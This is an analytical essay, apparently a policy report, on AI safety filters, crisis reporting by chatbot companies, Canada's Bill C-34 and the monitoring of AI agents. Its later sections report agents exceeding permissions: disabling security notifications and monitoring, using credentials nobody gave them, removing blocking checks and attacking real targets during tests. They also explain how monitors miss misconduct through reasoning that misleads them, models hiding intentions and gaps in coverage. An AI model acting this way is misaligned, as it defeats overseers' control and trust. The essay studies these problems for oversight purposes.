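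The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. The company's list puts writing exploits under high-risk dual use, which the filter should block, rather than in the safety margin. Anthropic can fairly reply that an attacker gains little from code that Haiku 4.5 could have written. The filter seems to have failed by Anthropic's own rules, but the failure probably did little harm. A law would have to specify whether the breach of the company's rules or the resulting harm matters.

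Anthropic also argued that a general standard of withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably right if the standard requires that filters have no bypasses at all, because no company can currently guarantee that. The government could answer that the standard only needs to cover models that their developers consider too dangerous without filters. But this narrower rule would give developers a reason not to admit how dangerous their models are.

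The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how the government would respond to the same bypass at another company.

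### The less filtered version returned first

On 26 June, Commerce let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas Fable 5's protection depended on filters that officials no longer trusted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had considered the "diversion risks", meaning the models ending up with the wrong users, and found the safeguards appropriate.

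The order also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, share information about significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The decision therefore didn't show other developers how good a filter has to be.

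### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses other techniques, including ones nobody has reported yet.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose attackers use ten techniques equally often and a filter blocks half of the attempts with each. If a new classifier raises the detection rate for one technique to 99% and changes nothing else, the filter blocks

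(0.99 + 9 × 0.50) / 10 = 54.9%

of all attempts. The overall miss rate falls only from 50% to about 45%, and it could rise again as attackers abandon the technique that no longer works.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes a similar criticism and adds that the model can still find the vulnerabilities, because the filter only detects and reroutes the request. It concludes that a classifier tuned to one technique does nothing against techniques not yet discovered. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a classifier trained on varied examples may also recognise related techniques. But Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts it tested or how much it varied their wording, so we can't judge how far the improvement extends.

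It's also unclear how much the fix changes in the cases Amazon reported. A flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user may get much the same answer. The new classifier is more useful when someone tries the technique on harder code, where Fable 5 could find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss.

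Anthropic acknowledges that since the fix, the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Since programmers are among Fable 5's main users, even a small increase could affect many people. The company enlarged its safety margin under pressure from a government that could penalise it for missing harmful requests but had no rule about false positives.

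CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This would be the best independent evidence in the dispute, but it is known only from Anthropic's summary. If the summary is accurate, experts in the Commerce Department thought highly of the filter, even though the department had restricted the model because the filter failed.

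### A proposed scale for bypasses

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners so that companies and governments can describe a bypass in the same terms. The scale scores a bypass on four questions.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
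| Breadth: how many different attacks does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does an attack take once someone knows the technique? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

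The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

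Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could have discovered it then, so a bypass that let a model do so would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. The unnamed official's account was that it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would put it near the top of the scale. Both could agree that the technique was easy to use. The scale alone wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it would have made clear that the two sides needed to test whether the bypass worked on tasks that other available models couldn't do.

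A drawback of this scale is that a bypass of one company's model is rated less severe once a second company releases an equally capable model without strong filters, even though attackers are at least as dangerous as before. The scale is reasonable for deciding which bypass a developer should fix first, but it would be a poor measure for a government concerned, like Jassy, about the abilities of all the leading models together.

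Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft, and it has no legal force. Some of the companies drafting it develop models that would be graded on it, so a regulator that adopted it would need someone independent to do the scoring.

Anthropic also opened a channel where anyone can report a suspected cybersecurity bypass of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel for requiring no confidentiality agreement and for letting researchers publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. However, Anthropic doesn't pay researchers for these reports, and the channel excludes bypasses involving biological or chemical weapons.

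### Loosening the biology filter

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it no longer considered this sufficient. One reason was a test in which models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The ability is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

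The broad filter sent many harmless questions, including ones about symptoms and laboratory results, to an older model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months while it developed a more precise filter. This defence is plausible, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in releasing the model sooner.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised the filter in August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research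 and drug development.

If 1,000 biology requests triggered the fallback before the revision, about 150 would do so after it. Most of the other 850 were probably harmless, given how much the original filter blocked, but the 85% figure can't confirm this. Raising the threshold alone could also reduce fallbacks by that much, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. A regulator would need the miss rates before and after the revision to know whether it reduced safety, but the announcement doesn't include them.

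## What should happen after a filter raises an alarm?

When Fable 5's filter flags a biology question, the software sends it to another model, and usually nothing more happens. A monitor can also flag a user who describes killing people. Someone then has to decide whether to warn that user, close the account or call the police, and this decision can be wrong even if the monitor was right. OpenAI has faced lawsuits over how it handled flags before a mass shooting in Canada and before a teenager's suicide in California. The shooting led the Canadian government to propose a law on chatbots.

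### The alarm before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after its automated tools and human investigators flagged it for violence. The company did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: her mother and brother at home, and five children and a teacher at the local secondary school. She then killed herself.

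OpenAI has said it didn't report the account because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. The company has since changed its guidelines and says it would have reported the account under the new ones.

A more accurate classifier would have made no difference here, because the detection worked. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the Canadian bill, said the company had made "an egregious human error" (CNA, *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting, faces*). OpenAI's explanation suggests instead that its staff applied a threshold that was too high. Training or a second opinion can reduce individual mistakes, but a reviewer who correctly applies a bad threshold will make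 the same decision every time.

An invented example shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the users who are planning serious violence, reviewers refer half of those to the police, and the police can prevent the attack in half of the referred cases. Together they prevent

0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 24%

of the attacks. A better monitor that flagged 99% would raise this only to 25%. If reviewers referred 80% of the flagged users instead of half, it would rise to 38%.

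### What the lawsuits allege

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*, the province accuses them of negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and selling a defective product. It wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. It also alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Varona, 2026, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If the province can prove this, OpenAI's leadership overruled reviewers who had judged the case correctly.

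The province claims that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, could have prevented the shooting. This will be hard to prove because about eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The province would have to show what the police could lawfully have done in June and why it would still have mattered in February. Outsiders also can't judge how alarming the conversations were. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to disclose them to provincial officials.

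Families in Tumbler Ridge have sued separately in California. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". They also claim that when the company closes an account for dangerous behaviour, it tells the user how to return, including how to get around a 30-day suspension. If that is true, a ban does little to keep a dangerous user away, and it could make the user harder to watch unless the company recognises them when they come back.

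OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much lower. In early September, pupils, staff and other witnesses announced 30 more lawsuits. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, 2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it would continue to engage in good faith. No court had tested the claims by then.

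The remark about "thousands" describes a real difficulty, whether or not anyone at OpenAI reasoned that way. A monitor may flag a crime novel as a plan, and a human reviewer can often correct that error. But a user may also sincerely write that they want to kill someone and never do it. Suppose 2,000 users a year write such things and two of them would go on to attack someone. If the company reports all 2,000, every report accurately describes what the user wrote, but only one in 1,000 concerns a future attacker. A better classifier may not help if future attackers write the same things as the other users, just as it can't separate criminals from professionals who send the same request for exploit code.

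This argument against reporting isn't conclusive, because the police may know things the company doesn't, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened someone before. A report that means little on its own could be worrying when combined with that information. But the police would also hold records of private conversations from many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

### Flags that lead to nothing

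In the Tumbler Ridge case, the flag at least led to a ban. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI never intervened by ending his conversations or alerting anyone, even though its moderation system flagged his messages for self-harm. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the system flagged 377 messages and gave 181 of them a score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%.

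OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

If the complaint's figures are right, a badly chosen threshold can't explain the lack of intervention, because even a threshold of 0.9 would have produced 23 detections. The scores apparently didn't trigger anything stronger than the chatbot's own replies. If OpenAI's figure is also right, the chatbot made the same recommendation over 100 times and then continued the conversation. The two accounts are compatible, and together they support making responses stronger when alarms recur.

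### Which chatbots Canada's bill covers

Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. Its best-known provision keeps children under 16 off social media, but the bill also creates duties for chatbots. The first-reading text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), defines a chatbot service by five features. The system communicates over the internet, is publicly accessible in Canada, holds human-like conversations, and produces answers that nobody has fully determined in advance. It must also be "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy.

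The word "capable" makes the definition broad. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* points out that a system can meet the definition even if no one designed or marketed it for relationships. The law firm expects the definition to cover general-purpose assistants, and says that ChatGPT and Claude meet the other four conditions. An assistant that only a company's own staff can use probably falls outside it. The duties apply only to services with a "significant" number of users, a threshold that later regulations will set, or to smaller services that the government designates as risky.

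The definition doesn't cover an open-weight model that someone runs offline on their own computer, because the model doesn't communicate over the internet. A user who fears a police report could therefore switch to one. Similarly, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Reuters he thinks children will move to smaller and riskier platforms that Canada can't effectively block.

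### Harmful content and penalties

An operator must take "adequate" measures to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content. The bill defines harmful content as intimate images shared without consent, sexual material involving children, content that induces a child to self-harm, bullying of a child, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorist content. A separate duty, which protects adults as well as children, covers harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as posing as a human or a doctor, manipulating users into an attachment that isolates them, or encouraging suicide. *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a Toronto paediatrician, told the committee studying the bill that chatbots had given detailed advice on swallowing large numbers of pills.

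The bill gives chatbot operators less guidance than it gives social networks. When the new Digital Safety Commission judges whether a network's measures are adequate, it must consider their effectiveness, the size of the service, the operator's resources and any discrimination. Under the bill, a network also need not adopt measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. The corresponding section on chatbots doesn't list these factors or include this protection for expression. The Commission must take freedom of expression and privacy into account when it writes regulations, but a chatbot operator has little in the bill itself to cite if someone demands a filter that blocks too much. Parliament could easily fix this by copying the missing paragraphs into the chatbot section.

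The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day counts as a separate violation. Disobeying an order from the Commission is an offence, and the operator can be fined up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. An operator can escape liability by proving it exercised due diligence, so a missed message wouldn't automatically lead to a penalty.

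None of this is law yet. Members of Parliament debated the bill in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), published on 5 December, describes Miller's appearance before the committee the previous week. After the committee finishes its amendments, the House and the Senate still have to pass the bill. Officials said in June that passage could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months, so the regulator would be in place around the end of 2028.

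### A duty to interrupt without a duty to search

The Canadian bill's crisis provision applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a person. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) describes companion chatbot laws in California and New York that concern suicidal users, while the Canadian duty also covers threats to others.

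Software can interrupt such a conversation only if it detects what the user has expressed. At first sight, this need for detection conflicts with another section of the bill, which states that nothing in it requires an operator to "proactively search content" on its service to identify harmful content.

The definitions remove much of the conflict. "Harmful content" means only the seven listed categories, and a user's message saying "I want to die" falls into none of them. The operator may therefore have to check every message for signs of a crisis even though it doesn't have to search for harmful content. On this reading the bill is consistent, but the section on searches protects chatbot users much less than it seems to. Signs of a crisis and harmful content also overlap somewhat, because a user's threat to kill someone may count as content that incites violence.

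A narrower reading would depend on what counts as a "search". A chatbot has to process each message to answer it, so a check at that moment might not count as a search, while a review of stored conversations would. An operator would then have to detect an intention that a user states plainly, as the user types it, but wouldn't have to analyse months of chats for a plan that emerges gradually. This would protect privacy better, but it would miss plans that become visible only across many conversations.

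Under either reading, an operator may still search voluntarily, because the section removes a requirement without banning searches. A cautious company that could lose 3% of its revenue would probably check everything. The bill also exempts private messages on social networks but has no such exemption for chatbots. Its duties therefore cover what a teenager confides to a chatbot, but not the same words sent to a friend in a private message.

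Detection is hardest when users don't say plainly what they mean. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* cites pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements about suicide but inconsistently to vague or passive ones. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more such messages, but would also interrupt philosophy students, nurses and people grieving for a relative.

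The bill does little to reveal how often this happens. Each operator must submit a digital safety plan that assesses how well its measures reduce harmful content and behaviour. For crisis detection, the plan must explain how the operator complies, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to assess effectiveness. Users will be able to report that the chatbot failed to respond to a crisis, and the operator must count those reports. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a complaint form, so this count would miss most of the failures. The Commission could require better figures by regulation.

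### When should a company call the police?

Although Tumbler Ridge prompted the chatbot rules, the bill would not oblige a company to report a user like the shooter. It would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, after consulting the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner. Operators would have to disclose their own criteria for reporting, "if any", and the number of reports they make. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services and AI* (2026), the government's announcement, describes the duty in crisis situations as being transparent about reporting thresholds.

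The guidelines will cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025, which required the attack to be imminent. It is also lower than the "reasonable grounds to believe" that the bill requires for a final decision to keep an image offline. The drafters evidently wanted the police to hear about uncertain cases. The guidelines won't cover users who threaten only themselves, because the bill relies on crisis services for them.

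Ministers and many of the bereaved want companies to report earlier. Miller told the committee that online hatred leads to suicides, self-harm and attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge, and that platforms must meet a "minimum basic standard". Eby argues that OpenAI's conduct proves such companies "cannot be trusted to regulate themselves". Their case is strong when a company's staff have read the messages and found them alarming, because the company has already invaded the user's privacy and a report could still save lives.

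Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, objected in March 2026 that reporting duties would bring surveillance into private exchanges. Companies already scan these exchanges and stop some answers, but under a reporting duty a scan can also lead to the police coming to the user's home. If users know this, some will stop writing about violent or suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot will not be able to direct them to help. Those with a reason to distrust the police may be the most likely to stop.

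Reporting also raises constitutional questions. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on how the bill affects the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists freedom of expression, liberty, equality and protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved, though it is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional. The protection against unreasonable search restrains the state, and OpenAI is a private company. But the more closely a company's reports follow a public body's guidelines, the easier it is to argue that the company is searching on the state's behalf.

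Other critics object mainly to the bill's vagueness. The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group that opposes the bill, expects its duties on harmful content and chatbots to encourage "over-censorship". Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article on the group's website, adds that unclear duties and large penalties would shape how companies act as intermediaries between users and the police. Evan Light, who studies technology and privacy at the University of Toronto, called the bill underdeveloped. Geist (2026) complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations and to a commission that doesn't exist yet.

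It makes sense for Parliament to delegate some of the detail, because it can't easily revise a threshold when the evidence changes. But vague rules do the most harm where the law punishes one kind of error more than the other. An operator that fails to interrupt a suicidal user risks a penalty, but the chatbot duties contain no penalty for interrupting a user or calling the police needlessly. Unless the guidelines also specify when a company should not call the police, an operator worried about penalties will report too much.

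### Matching the response to the error

A company can respond mildly to a weak signal and save severe responses for strong ones. The entries below are judgments, not measurements.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | What may happen if a person in real danger doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive message with a helpline number | A few lost seconds, some irritation | Someone who would have accepted help doesn't learn where to find it |
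| Pause in the conversation | The user loses a service that may have been a comfort | The chatbot continues an exchange that is making the crisis worse |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Software alone decides, and may misread the context |
| Call to a parent | A teenager loses privacy, which is dangerous in an abusive home | Nobody nearby knows to stay with the child or lock away pills and weapons |
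| Police report | An investigation, a record, or armed officers at the door | Nobody with the power to stop an attack knows about it |

Software can automatically send a supportive message even when the alarm threshold is low, but that is a weak response to someone who plans to kill others, and a suicide helpline may not help them much. The Canadian bill calls for a service "appropriate to the situation", but a service for people planning violence may be hard to find in the middle of the night.

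Under a California proposal that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described in April, a chatbot would show a warning when it first detects a crisis, acknowledging the user's distress and giving the number of a crisis line. If it detected another crisis within 72 hours, it would have to pause the conversation. If the figures in the Raine complaint are right, this rule would very probably have forced a pause in that case.

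Waiting for a second detection also reduces false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user sends 50 messages in 72 hours. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

while the chance of two or more is only about 0.12%. In practice the errors would often go together, because a novelist who writes about suicide will use the same words all week. The rule also has a cost in misses, since a person who mentions suicide once and then falls silent never gets beyond the warning.

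A call to a parent or the police should normally wait until a person has read the conversation, because the call can't be undone and a reviewer can at least tell fiction from a stated plan. There should be enough reviewers to reach the most urgent alarms within minutes. For a suicidal teenager, a parent is often the better contact, unless the conversation suggests that the parent is part of the problem. For a threat to other people, the police may be the only ones who can intervene. Requiring that the attack be imminent is too strict, because few people tell a chatbot when they plan to act. A better test seems to be a credible intention combined with at least one of a named target, access to a weapon or repeated planning, even though most of the people it identifies would never have acted.

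Whatever test a company adopts, someone outside the company needs to be able to see how it applies that test. Under the Canadian bill, the count would include a company's reports to the police, but not the cases in which reviewers considered a report and decided against it. It would have left out OpenAI's June 2025 decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

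## Can one AI system catch another that exceeds its instructions?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the danger came from the user, but with an AI agent it can also come from the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent inside the company whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. The user's request was harmless and the agent produced no dangerous text, so input and output filters had nothing harmful to block. To catch this kind of error, a monitor has to compare what the agent does with what the user allowed.

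### Why regulators took an interest

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents and later found a fourth, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The instructions for Anthropic's models described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in its tests of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026).

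On 31 July, senior European Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). Their remark creates no new duty, but it suggests how the Commission may interpret Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks but does not name a technique. A provider that lets AI agents run unmonitored will now find it harder to argue that its measures are adequate.

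### What a monitor can read

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a backup that keeps failing. The agent takes 400 steps over three hours. It reads error logs, finds an administrator's password in a settings file, logs in with it, and deletes an employee's archive to free disk space. The backup then works.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent uses a password nobody gave it to delete someone else's folder. A monitor that reads single actions would find only a delete command, which agents run many times a day for good reasons. A monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions could also detect that the agent wasn't given the password and didn't own the folder. The agent's written chain of thought might include a sentence such as "the archive looks old, so nobody will miss it", which would show that the deletion was deliberate. When OpenAI had other AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour,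 it found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

A long task is harder to judge than one answer, partly because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user said hours earlier. Agents also periodically summarise their earlier work to fit within the limited amount of text they can process at once. A monitor that reads only the recent part of the record may therefore miss the user's original permission or prohibition.

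False alarms also add up. A monitor that judges each of the 400 steps separately and wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 has about a 33% chance of raising at least one false alarm during the task, provided its errors are independent. Judging the whole task once would give the monitor only one chance to raise a false alarm, but the verdict would come after the agent had deleted the archive.

A monitor's alarm also may not show whether an agent intended harm. Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review about a million tasks by coding agents. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the company says most of the flagged events reflected misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. The damage can be the same either way, but clearer instructions may be enough for an overeager agent, while a company should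 probably withdraw one that knowingly works against its users.

### Twenty-two monitors on the same cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and ten open-source. Each monitor received a task with a finished solution and had to decide whether the solution contained misbehaviour. The 3,010 solutions came in pairs, one good and one bad for the same task, so a monitor couldn't score well just by treating certain tasks as suspicious.

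The test covers three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In sycophancy and bias cases, a hint in the question leads the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers kept such a case only if the model had answered correctly without the hint. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole to make the work appear successful without achieving its purpose, for example by inventing citations. Two experts had to agree on each of these cases.

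| Kind of misbehaviour | Solutions | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Lowest of the three | Rise sharply when the monitor has to quote evidence |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | High | Low |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Moderate, but very different between monitors | Moderate, but very different between monitors |

Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively little but raised somewhat more false alarms, while two Llama 3.1 models wrongly flagged many good solutions. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is an "inherent" tension between safety and usefulness, but their evidence for this is moderate. Across the monitors, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54, which accounts for only about 29% of the variation. Many monitors also did worse than another one on both measures,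 so a company that chooses badly can get more misses and more false alarms.

The researchers also asked the monitors to quote the passage that proved the misbehaviour, a requirement a regulator might like because quotations are easy to check. The monitors then missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more harmless solutions, perhaps because they could usually find something to quote. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, where the fault is often spread across the whole text.

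Training a monitor on known misbehaviour mainly helped it catch the same kind. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the same monitor then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Another version, trained on sycophancy in question answering, missed little misbehaviour of almost any kind because it flagged most solutions, including between 64% and 93% of the good ones. Even after training on all 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before fine-tuning. Training a monitor on past incidents could therefore make it worse at catching new kinds of misbehaviour.

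These results probably don't transfer directly to real agents at work. The "permission" cases are question answering and code generation, so they are closer to ordinary content filtering than to catching an agent that oversteps inside a live system. Most of the texts were no more than several thousand tokens long, far shorter than the record of a task that takes hours. Half of the solutions were bad, whereas serious misconduct by real agents is rare, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct in real use. The tests also focused on cheaper models, and a company might do better with a stronger one.

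### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

OpenAI calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. A monitor should therefore do better when it can read the chain of thought.

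METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that in one incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. Diario TI, which cites the figures, suggests that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor.

This explanation fits the findings of the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, and that the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people. A monitor that reads "this is only a simulation" just before an attack has a reason to let the attack pass, so a sincere mistake in the model's reasoning can mislead the monitor as effectively as concealment.

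People make the same error. In an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, human reviewers who saw an agent's code along with the agent's own explanation tended to accept its stated intention (Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026)).

METR's two percentages come from a single incident, in which many of the actions were probably similar, so they aren't general detection rates. We also don't have the false positive rates, so we can't tell whether removing the reasoning made the monitor more accurate or only more likely to raise alarms. Still, the gap is large enough to justify a precaution, such as running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigating if either run raises an alarm. In this incident, that would have caught at least half of the actions, but it would roughly double the computation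 and add false alarms.

A model might also stop writing down the thoughts that would give it away. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is under no "optimization pressure". Suppose developers penalise a model during training whenever it writes that it plans to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. Someone who reads only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases. Developers therefore have to avoid training against the reasoning if they want to keep using it as evidence, and it is some of the best evidence they have. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data.

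Views on how far to trust a model's chain of thought as evidence changed as models improved. In a discussion of an earlier OpenAI post, *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, one participant called "our models" "very monitorable" and said they seemed unable to control their chain of thought. Another objected that OpenAI had set a low bar by checking its monitor against problems that employees reported. By October 2026, OpenAI held that models such as Astra had gained some control over what their reasoning reveals. Google DeepMind wrote that reading models' reasoning will no longer be enough if they learn to hide it.

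This means that a monitor's miss rate can rise when a company releases a new model, even if the monitor stays the same. It doesn't prove that Astra hides its intentions. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe a related problem, in which the monitor judges a new model by what was normal for the old one until someone updates the monitor's rules.

### How much the monitors cover

A monitor can only catch misconduct in what it reads. Google DeepMind proposes to measure monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect misconduct and response time. The July incidents exposed gaps in coverage. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident began during evaluations in which the company had not activated its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in a part of its traffic that it reviewed only by sampling 0.2%, so even a monitor that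 never made a mistake would have had a one-in-500 chance of reading any particular transcript.

The share of misconduct that a company detects is roughly the share of traffic it monitors multiplied by the monitor's detection rate. In June, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system in July and August and found that about 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that should have been monitored might have escaped review between May and July. If the monitor catches 90% of the misconduct it reads, the company misses about 10% of all misconduct at 99.9% coverage and 19% at 90% coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults.

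Outside testers found that simple changes could weaken or avoid monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)).

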